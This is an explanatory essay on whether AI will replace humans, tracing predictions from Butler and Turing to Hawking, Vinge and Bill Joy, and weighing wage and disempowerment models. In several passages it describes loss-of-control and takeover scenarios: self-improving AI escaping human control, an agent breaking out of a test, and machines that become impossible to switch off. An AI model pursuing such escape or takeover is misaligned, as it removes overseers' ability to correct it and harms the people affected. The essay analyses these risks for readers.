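# Will AI replace humans, and is technology moving faster than people can adapt?

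## What does it mean to say that AI will replace humans?

In 2017 the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had been warning about artificial intelligence (AI) for several years, told the magazine *Wired*, "I fear that AI may replace humans altogether." AI means machines that do things for which people normally need intelligence, such as writing text or planning a route. Company executives, United Nations scientists and academics now make similar claims, and many add that technology is advancing faster than people, laws and institutions can prepare for it. Both claims are vague enough that two people can agree with them and still expect quite different futures.

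### What Hawking said

In *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence 'may replace humans altogether'*, Sulleyman (2017) quotes Hawking's reasoning that, since people design computer viruses, "someone will design AI that improves and replicates itself", and the result would be "a new form of life that outperforms humans". On this reading, machines would replace the whole species. Hawking made a narrower claim about employment in a December 2016 newspaper article, which domain-b's *Stephen Hawking again warns against AI, says it could replace humans* (2017) quotes. He wrote that AI would probably extend job losses "deep into the middle classes" and leave people only the most caring, creative or supervisory roles.

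Hawking's remark in *Wired* doesn't mention robots, but reporters added them. Price (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that Hawking expected robots to replace humanity completely. The machines in this debate differ considerably. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape so that it can work in places built for people ("android" usually means one that also looks human). An autonomous machine, such as a driverless car, chooses and carries out its actions without a person directing each one. An AI agent may have no body. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as an AI system that uses tools and interacts with its environment to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight", for example by creating files or passing tasks to other agents. Any of these could take over someone's work, but only AI that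 improves and copies itself fits Hawking's description. Hawking also suggested that humans could be replaced by biological means. According to de Haldevang (2018), in *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens*, his last book describes genetically engineered "superhumans" taking over.

Hawking described the process in 2015 in answers to Reddit users, reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). He said that once an AI becomes better than people at designing AI, it could improve itself without human help. This "intelligence explosion" might end in machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails. Such a machine is usually called a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. In Hawking's account, it could harm people without malice, much as an engineer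 might flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric project.

Hawking gave no date in the remark. Galeon (2017) wrote near the top of *Stephen Hawking warns AI could replace humanity* that AI "will soon become super intelligent", but conceded further down that Hawking had offered no timetable. In 2015, Hawking had said that computers would overtake humans "at some point within the next 100 years" (Manchester University, *Stephen Hawking on A.I*). Later that year he advised the Reddit users to distrust anyone who claimed to know for sure whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetime.

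Hawking also didn't give a probability, and "fear" and "may" are compatible with either 5% or 60%. *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty* (Detrick, 2017) reported that, days after the *Wired* interview, he told a conference in Lisbon that the creation of effective AI might be civilization's greatest event or its worst, and added, "We just don't know." Price therefore attributed to him a certainty that he disclaimed when she changed "may replace" to "will actually replace".

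### Four claims in the same words

In everyday use, saying that AI will replace humans often means that machines will take over tasks and jobs. Survey researchers have tried to define complete replacement more precisely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, used two definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply. Respondents put full automation much later, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that beat workers at every task ought to beat them at every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, found the same kind of gap. It reported a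 50% chance that machines outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations are fully automatable only by 2116, so the change of wording moved the date by 69 years. A similar survey one year earlier had put these two dates 13 and 48 years later, so neither deserves much weight as a forecast.

Both tests also concern capability, meaning what a system can do in a test or demonstration. Deployment is regular use in real work, which excludes trials, pilot projects and shipments of robots to a warehouse. Only after employers deploy machines can displacement follow, in which people lose a task, job or decision to them. The jobs claim will be fully true when there is no occupation in which an employer would choose a person over a machine. To be testable, a partial version of the claim must specify an occupation, an amount and a date. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's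 AI division, came fairly close in February 2026. As the Australian university UTS (2026) paraphrased him, AI would completely absorb white-collar jobs within 12 to 18 months, so by August 2027 at the latest, and he named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers. The verdict could still depend on whether "absorb" means that AI can do the work or that firms have let the lawyers go.

People could keep their jobs, or live comfortably without them, and still lose their say in how the economy and the state are run. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the main statement of the claim that machines could take over these decisions, even if no machine seeks power. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens than one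 funded by taxes on their wages.

AI replaces humans, rather than just making decisions for them, when people can no longer take those decisions back. Voters, customers and workers who wanted a different outcome would then have no way to get it. No single day would mark the change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the supposed result as an effectively irreversible "systemic drift", in contrast to the sudden takeover of older accounts. It also points out that the gradual accounts assume, explicitly or not, that AI will progress without interruption. If progress stalled for some decades, the drift might well stall too.

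A seizure of control would be easier to recognize. Bengio and colleagues describe a loss of control as a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If an AI agent broke out of a test and its operators shut it down the next day, the incident might be serious, but it would not be a takeover. Extinction needs no such qualification, but it is a further event, because people might lose control and survive. Survey questions tend not to separate the two. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of Grace's respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes "as bad as human extinction", a phrase that also covers futures in which people survive in terrible conditions.

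Hawking's "new form of life" suggests another meaning, that machines will succeed humanity as its heirs. The computer scientist Richard Sutton defended this view in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession to digital intelligence "or augmented humans" is inevitable. The argument depends mostly on the last claim, which Sutton asserts in the interview without defending it, and he does not say when succession will happen.

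Part of Sutton's claim is factual. Succession will have happened when machines, or people merged with them, hold most of the world's resources and power and design their own successors, even if humans are still around. Observation can't settle whether to regard those machines as offspring or as usurpers, which Sutton called "our choice". Patel replied that kinship is not much comfort, since Nazis were human too and nobody would gladly hand the future to them. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay hostile to the view, adds that defenders of succession switch between two claims: that some form of it may happen some day and may even be desirable, and that whatever form comes about if nobody prevents it will be good. Arguments for the first claim don't support the second.

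These four outcomes can happen separately. Machines could do all paid work while humans stay firmly in control, and a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) could kill everyone in a year of full employment. A layoff figure is therefore evidence about jobs, but very weak evidence about extinction unless someone explains how job losses would lead to it.

### Where AGI fits

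Many forecasts give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, rather than for any of these outcomes. Definitions of AGI vary. Bengio and colleagues require a system to equal or surpass human performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% using test batteries that psychologists built for people. The AI systems of 2025 did not meet that standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that their profile was "jagged", very strong on tasks that reward knowledge but critically weak in basic functions such as storing long-term memories, whereas the definition requires them to match people in every area. AI systems have advanced since then, but a machine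 that beats most adults at difficult examinations can still qualify as AGI under one definition and fail under another.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most of the popular definitions of AGI, including that of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who says AGI should do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. The paper objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as moving around. The omission matters a lot for the question of replacement, because AGI in Hassabis's sense could arrive before any robot can clean a hotel room. AGI is also a capability, so its arrival would not by itself mean that anyone had lost a job or a vote.

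### The claim about pace

The claim that technology is moving faster than people can adapt does not depend on AI replacing anyone. Dickinson (2026) wrote in *AI explained*, for the UN's news service, that AI is moving faster than governments can keep up. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that capabilities are "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". A decade earlier, in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2016) described a race between the growing power of technology and people's efforts to gain the wisdom to handle it. Hawking used almost the same image in 2015.

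Claims that AI progress outpaces readiness compare two rates. They mean that the preparation the technology requires, in laws, safety methods and trained people, is growing faster than the preparation in place, so that any shortfall widens. Readiness can also be too low without falling further behind. Bengio and colleagues judge current techniques for managing AI's risks to be "improving but insufficient", which could be true even if the shortfall shrank every year. Required and actual preparation have no common unit, so in practice people compare stand-ins, such as the difficulty of the tasks AI can do and the number of laws in force.

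The claim that technology is moving faster than people can adapt is about rates, so it could be true whether or not AI replaces humans. AI might keep getting better at forging video and finding flaws in software, never come close to replacing anyone, and still leave regulators further behind each year. One of Hawking's warnings was also about the speed of technology rather than replacement. *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally 'Destroy Us All'* (Abramson, 2017) reported that in March 2017 he worried about rapid technological advance in the hands of a naturally aggressive species, a threat that comes from people.

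Machines could take over all paid work without people falling behind, if the change took eighty years and governments updated the rules on taxes, pensions and ownership as it happened. Hawking thought that everyone could enjoy "a life of luxurious leisure" if the owners of the machines shared the wealth.

Some lag is also deliberate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may entrench rules that do not work if it acts before the evidence is in, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. A legislature that prefers to wait will always trail the technology somewhat. Whether it trails too far depends on how bad and how reversible the harm would be in the meantime, which we cannot learn by comparing the speeds of legislation and technology.

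### Predictions, warnings and recommendations

Hawking made predictions, warnings and recommendations about AI, and each kind of statement needs to be judged differently. He predicted that computers will overtake humans within a hundred years. In 2014 he warned the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", meaning that this may happen unless we act. He also recommended that researchers start at once to aim for "beneficial intelligence" rather than undirected intelligence, and Galeon records that he favored some form of world government and a ban on AI agents for military use. None of these is a call to slow AI research in general, though someone reading the headlines might have assumed one.

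A prediction with a date can be tested. Suleyman's will have failed if accountants are still at work in August 2027. A warning is harder to test. If the harm doesn't happen, that may be because people acted in time or because the danger was never real, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone. A warning is close to untestable unless the person giving it states what action would prevent the harm, by when, and how likely the harm is otherwise.

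Recommendations depend on values and trade-offs as well as probabilities. Someone might accept a 10% chance of catastrophe and still oppose a slowdown because it would delay medicine or let a more reckless developer take the lead. In Grace's survey, at least a large minority of respondents gave a 10% or greater chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Sutton is much surer than Hawking was that machines will succeed us, yet he advises people to "think positively about it".

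## How old is the prediction, and what became of earlier dates?

The idea that machines will succeed humanity is about eighty years older than the electronic computer. On June 13, 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to machinery.

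He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had descended from the lever and evolved according to their usefulness to people, as animals evolve by natural selection. The pocket watch had evolved from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. The speed of the process struck him most. Machinery was advancing with "gigantic strides" while animals and plants changed slowly, and he concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, rather than kill them. People would probably be comfortable, because machines would need them for building and repairs until machines could reproduce on their own.

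Butler gave no date and called the outcome "simply a question of time". He urged his readers to destroy every machine immediately, and said that if they could not, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how serious he was, since he also imagined courtship between steam engines. Two years later he wrote to the same newspaper that machines were extensions of the human body, which is nearly the opposite view. He developed these ideas further in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

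The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. In the play, whose title is short for "Rossum's Universal Robots", a company manufactures artificial workers, who eventually revolt and kill almost all of humanity. They are flesh and blood rather than metal. The Computer Museum (1987) credits the play's popularity with spreading the word "robot", which the museum translates as "worker", though the Czech *robota* is closer to "forced labor". The play was not a forecast, but it made the robot uprising a familiar idea.

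Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, made the prediction in earnest in a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He discussed intellectuals who feared that thinking machines would take their jobs, then argued that such machines would soon outstrip us because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. These are reasons to expect machines to become cleverer than people, but they don't explain how cleverer machines would gain control.

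The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closer to an explanation, one that did not require machines to be cleverer than people. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he attacked the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. He wrote that we may eventually be able to understand any machine, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. People also need to notice in time that a machine is going wrong. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if we cannot intervene in time, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really want.

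Wiener already had a small example of machines escaping their makers' control in checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He gave no date for when machines would dominate people, and even for master-level chess he reported only that friends in the field expected it in 10 to 25 years.

### Dates from the first AI researchers

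Other researchers of Wiener's time were less cautious. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a lecture by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research. They said that machines that think, learn and create already existed and "in a visible future" would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. They gave no year for this but predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

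Simon's most famous prediction was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, found it in a text from 1960, though people usually date it to 1965. The confusion probably comes from Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which the web guide *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001* lists as the same work as his 1960 *New Science of Management Decision*. The deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 counting from the later book.

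Simon's claim is also milder in context. He was describing what machines would be able to do, and he expected them to be used for only part of that work. By the principle of comparative advantage, machines would take the tasks in which their lead over people was greatest, and people would keep the rest even if machines could do those too. He thought people would keep working in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in services that depend on meeting face to face. His forecast of how work would be divided has proved much more accurate than his often-quoted forecast of what machines would be able to do.

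The most notorious early date may never have been a real forecast. In *Shaky, the first electronic person* (*Life*, November 20, 1970), the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied it, wrote a long rebuttal and later said that Darrach had made the quotation up.

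There are good reasons to believe him. Muehlhauser shows that Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagined Shakey exploring the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent much time with Darrach said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. On the other hand, Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalls that in 1993 a former associate warned him of Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and told him not to use any remark that Minsky hadn't made three times. So Minsky may well have said something of the kind, but the quotation is poor evidence of what he believed. A better guide is his written prediction from 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's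 realm".

I. J. Good, the British mathematician who first described an intelligence explosion, kept changing his predicted date. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought a machine far surpassing any human intellect would more likely than not arrive before the end of the century, and in 1970 he estimated 1994, give or take ten years.

People still repeat these quotations because they are striking, but they give a skewed picture of what the field believed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also reports, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. The largest group, 42%, said it would take more than 50 years, or until after 2022.

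### Forecasts from computing power

The next generation of forecasters extrapolated from hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain, projected when computers would match it, and presented intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge reports that most participants at an August 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years, so between 2002 and 2032. Moravec had put the brain at about ten trillion operations a second. The largest supercomputers passed that figure by 2002 but did not reach human-level intelligence. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than Moravec assumed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak.

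Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterward "the human era will be ended." He called this the Singularity, a point beyond which our existing models of the world stop working. He knew that enthusiasts had already been promising such things for thirty years, so he gave a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

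Vinge also described what we would see if he was wrong. Hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines, and nothing would ever "wake up". Few forecasters in this history were so explicit about how their predictions might fail. He continued to take that possibility seriously, and his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

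Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, chose a later year. His *March of the Machines* (1997) includes a scenario for 2050 in which machines rule and people serve them. The scenario resembles Butler's, except that Butler assured readers the machines would treat us kindly.

### Bill Joy's case for giving up research

In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long warning by Bill Joy, the chief scientist and a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or fuse with them. A book by Kurzweil then led him to a passage about people who let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions become too complex for humans, and turning the machines off "would amount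 to suicide". The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw merit in this argument, which is an early version of the argument about gradual disempowerment.

Joy's own argument was about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He thought all three differed from earlier dangers because their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many". An engineered germ could spread as a plague, and tiny machines that reproduced in the wild could consume the living world, which nanotechnologists called the "gray goo" scenario.

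His second concern was that small groups or even individuals might misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone, whereas a country had needed rare materials and closely guarded information to build a nuclear weapon. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century largely in their own laboratories, but companies were developing these technologies for profit, which gave them little reason to publicize the dangers.

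Like Moravec, Joy based his prediction about robots on the growth in computing power. He had expected that growth to reach physical limits around 2010, but advances in molecular electronics persuaded him that it could continue for another thirty years. By 2030, he thought, computers might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for an intelligent robot, and from there it was "only a small step to a robot species". That step looks much larger than he allowed, because a robot that can think still needs mines, chip factories and a power supply before it can make another robot. Joy admitted that in his own work he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because software was so fragile.

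Joy's main lesson, which he took from the physicists who built the atomic bomb, was that scientists should consider the consequences of their work before momentum builds up. The physicists began because they feared Hitler would get a bomb first, but they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy thought this was mostly due to momentum, since the first test was close. They also went ahead although an early calculation had suggested that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. After Hiroshima many of them were horrified, and a plan to put nuclear weapons under international control reached the United Nations in 1946. The plan failed, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the arms race was under way. Joy thought his own generation had less excuse, because it faced no enemy comparable to Hitler.

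He considered two other ways to avoid the dangers and rejected both. Emigrating into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the emigrants. Defensive shields, such as an artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines, could be as dangerous as the things they guarded against. He instead proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for others, followed by the international conventions against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Inspectors would have to verify compliance, and scientists would swear something like the Hippocratic oath and report violations.

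The biological precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a huge secret weapons program, and the convention has no inspectorate to catch such cheating. Joy conceded that inspection would be harder still for technologies with large commercial markets, and that it would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. Vinge had already stated the main objection in 1993, arguing that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first." Joy answered that countries have sometimes held back, and the treaties partly support him. But countries gave up germ weapons partly because the weapons had little military use, and AI has considerable military use.

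John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied by comparing Joy's fears with the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. They argued that both camps had extrapolated from the technology and ignored how society would shape it. This is a fair objection to Joy's timetable but less so to his warning, because the risk of nuclear war was real even though the war didn't come. Kurzweil accepted narrow limits, such as a ban on nanomachines that can replicate in the wild, but thought broad renunciation would require a totalitarian state and drive the work underground. The computer designer Danny Hillis had told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Others told Joy that none of this was new, and he answered that knowing about a danger is no reason not to act on it.

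### What became of the dates

Butler, Turing and Wiener set no deadline for machines to take over. These forecasts did have one, or something close to it:

| Claim | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Friends of Wiener, 1960: machines play master-level chess | 1970 to 1985 | Met. The program Belle reached master rank in 1983 |
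| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed. AI can do much intellectual work, but no machine can do every physical job |
| Good, 1965: a machine far surpasses every human intellect (more probable than not) | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | "Within a generation", so about 1997 | Missed, but much closer now |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed): a machine has average human general intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, if he said it |
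| Moravec, 1988: computers match the brain's raw power | 2002 to 2032, as Vinge reports it | Met on Moravec's own estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence | 2023 in his summary; 2030 at the latest in his text | Open. AI beats the best people in some fields, not in nearly all |
| Warwick, 1997: machines rule | 2050 | Open |
| Joy, 2000: "assemblers" that build products molecule by molecule (quite likely) | 2020 | Missed |
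| Joy, 2000: an intelligent robot is possible | 2030 | Open |

A missed date shows that the forecaster misjudged how hard the problem was, not that the event will never happen. Simon and Newell were badly wrong about when a computer would become chess champion, but anyone who decided in 1968 that no computer ever would was also wrong.

Many early researchers also believed, wrongly, that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue won at chess but could do almost nothing else. The victory that Simon and Newell predicted did happen, but it meant much less than their colleagues had expected.

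Repeated misses should still lower our confidence, especially when forecasters keep using the same reasoning. Moravec and Joy both reasoned from computing power. The hardware arrived more or less on schedule but human-level intelligence did not, so hardware trends alone are a poor basis for predicting a date. The failures of the 1960s are less relevant to AI today because the methods have changed. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the programming techniques of the time would not produce general intelligence, and Muehlhauser judges him largely right. Shannon suggested in 1961 that tasks such as translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. That description fits the neural networks behind current AI reasonably well.

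Those networks have also made some of the old predictions look more plausible. In 2016 Muehlhauser called the boldest of them "wildly unrealistic". But AI systems now write large programs, prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians and converse on almost any subject, so Minsky's 1967 prediction about the compartments of intellect looks a few decades early rather than absurd. Predictions about physical work have gained less plausibility. Butler thought machines would depend on us until they could reproduce without our help, which they still can't do.

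## By what steps could machines displace people?

Butler expected machines to look after people for as long as the machines needed them. Later writers have asked what would happen once that need ended, and they describe three main routes to displacement. The first is economic. AI does most work more cheaply than people, wages fall, and companies and governments that no longer depend on people gradually stop serving them. The second is loss of control, which could come faster. AI systems, perhaps after improving their own design, become so capable that nobody can stop them. The third is succession, in which people deliberately hand the world over to machines. Each route depends on several conditions, some much more doubtful than others.

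### The wage ceiling

Suppose a bookkeeper charges $40 an hour, and an AI system starts doing an hour's worth of the same work, equally well, for $2. A client who stays with the bookkeeper pays $38 more for each hour of work, and competitors who switch can undercut that client. Habit and loyalty may protect the bookkeeper for a while, but nobody can earn much more than $2 for an hour of that work for long. This limit on pay applies even where AI hasn't replaced anyone, because clients only need to be able to switch. The bookkeeper can avoid it by finding work that AI can't do so cheaply, but if AI can do everything, its price limits pay for every kind of work.

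Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what would then happen to a whole economy. He defines AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work, including physical work, given enough computing power ("compute"). A worker can earn at most A × C an hour, where C is the compute needed to reproduce an hour of the worker's labor and A is what a unit of compute earns in its other uses. If the hour takes four units and each unit earns 50 cents elsewhere, the ceiling is $2. Pay doesn't fall to zero, because compute is scarce and a person who does the job frees some of it. But once AI can do everything that growth requires, the economy grows with the supply of compute while the ceiling stays fixed, so the workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. In a second version of the model, where AI also advances technology, wages can rise, though always more slowly than output.

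Total wages in Restrepo's model still end up at least as high as before AGI. A group of workers could always form a separate economy and produce what they used to, so in an efficient economy they must earn at least that much by staying. This argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A separate community would also need farmland and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts this but expects AI to expand the supply of both.

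Many individual workers can also lose out even when the total is healthy. When AI takes over the last task that only a certain kind of worker could do, those workers lose the extra pay they earned for being scarce. Restrepo finds that wages adjust smoothly if a shortage of compute limits automation. If automation instead depends on a technical breakthrough, pay can drop on the day the breakthrough arrives.

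### The reply from comparative advantage

Simon relied on comparative advantage in 1960, and it is still the standard reply. The economics blogger Noah Smith gives a popular version in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted 2026). In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment and a human doctor produces $200, but the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using that compute for medicine would waste $1,000, so the human sees the patient even though the AI is five times better at it.

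This is compatible with the wage ceiling, because comparative advantage determines who should do which task, "not what anyone gets paid", as *On comparative advantage and AGI* puts it. Since the AI is five times as productive, replacing the human hour takes a fifth of the compute. That fifth costs $400 as long as the whole amount could earn $2,000 in engineering, so the ceiling is well above the doctor's $200. If compute becomes so plentiful that its next-best use is worth only $10, a fifth of it costs $2. The doctor still has a comparative advantage in medicine and still has a job, but nobody will pay more than $2 an hour for it.

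So the disagreement is mostly about the future price of compute. Smith argues that it won't collapse, because a society made rich by AI will keep finding more valuable uses for compute. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Phil Trammell described Moore's law, the long trend toward cheaper chips, as halving the value of computation every 18 months. Patel pointed out that the H100, a chip widely used for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because better models had made its time more valuable. One chip's rent at two points in time is weak evidence against several decades of falling prices, though a rise is what we would expect if Smith is right.

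Smith also says that comparative advantage protects human pay only if something limits the supply of AI without limiting people too, a condition that people who cite him often leave out. A shortage of chip factories would meet this condition, but a shortage of energy would not, because people need energy as well, and AI companies could bid up its price until many people couldn't afford food or fuel. This is roughly what happened to horses. They kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but the land for stables and the labor of caring for them became more valuable in other uses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that the number of horses has fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890, and by 90% in Europe. Smith thinks governments would step in before the same thing happened to voters.

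Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that wages could fall very low. He starts from a standard formula for a country's output, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A here is the level of technology. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. If AI can substitute for people in every task, each running copy adds to L. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, chosen for illustration, a tenfold increase in labor with no new capital cuts the wage by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage doesn't change.

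Land complicates this, because nobody can build more of it. Suppose b is 0.3 and land accounts for the remaining 0.1. A tenfold increase in both labor and capital then lowers the wage by about 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology would cancel the loss. The effect is small in this example, and Barnett thinks innovation may more than offset it for many years. He expects wages to fall eventually because innovation must run into physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years, for example, would multiply output by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

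In an economy without AI, wages can't stay below subsistence, because workers would starve and the resulting labor shortage would push wages back up. AI removes this floor if running another copy costs less than a person needs to live on, because firms can keep adding copies even after wages fall below subsistence. Comparative advantage would still hold, but it would no longer keep wages high enough to live on. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100, though the model itself doesn't produce any dates. His guesses concern only wages, and people might still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

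The wage argument's most doubtful premise is that AI can do everything cheaply. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumptions to reflect the observation that mathematics is easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are hard. If essential physical work needs far more compute than is available, people continue doing it for a long time and keep a share of the growing income. They keep that share forever only if some of the work is impossible to automate or compute stops growing.

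People may also keep work that customers value because a person does it. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Patel about an experiment in which participants spent real money on an art print. When there was only one copy, they paid much more if a human had made it. When they learned there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply, while the price of the AI-made print didn't change. Imas suspects buyers were paying for a connection with the artist, and he thinks a doctor who delivers a diagnosis in person might earn a similar premium.

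Such jobs could survive but matter little to the economy. Trammell imagined a Mongolian economist long ago predicting that once machines supply everyone with enough transport, yogurt and yurts, people will spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, inventors created thousands of new products, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny.

### From low wages to lost influence

A fall in pay doesn't by itself leave people powerless. Retired people have no wages, but they still vote and own property. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and five co-authors published in January 2025, tries to explain how a fall in pay could lead to a loss of power, looking at the economy, culture and the state in turn.

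In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Strikes also depend on companies needing workers. If AI does the work, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, or to the AI systems themselves if the law lets them hold property. This can happen without any company intending it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to faster competitors, and students will stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers more reason to automate.

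On one account, culture is a population of ideas that compete to spread. Until now ideas have needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI can write, recommend and repeat ideas without people, so a harmful ideology could outlast the community it destroys. An early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their text entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now slip into the same behavior with little prompting. The harm was small, but the pattern survived partly because models can easily reproduce it.

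States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments introduced mass schooling and wider voting rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing recruits. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order to shoot. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that check, and a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would lose less by ignoring its citizens.

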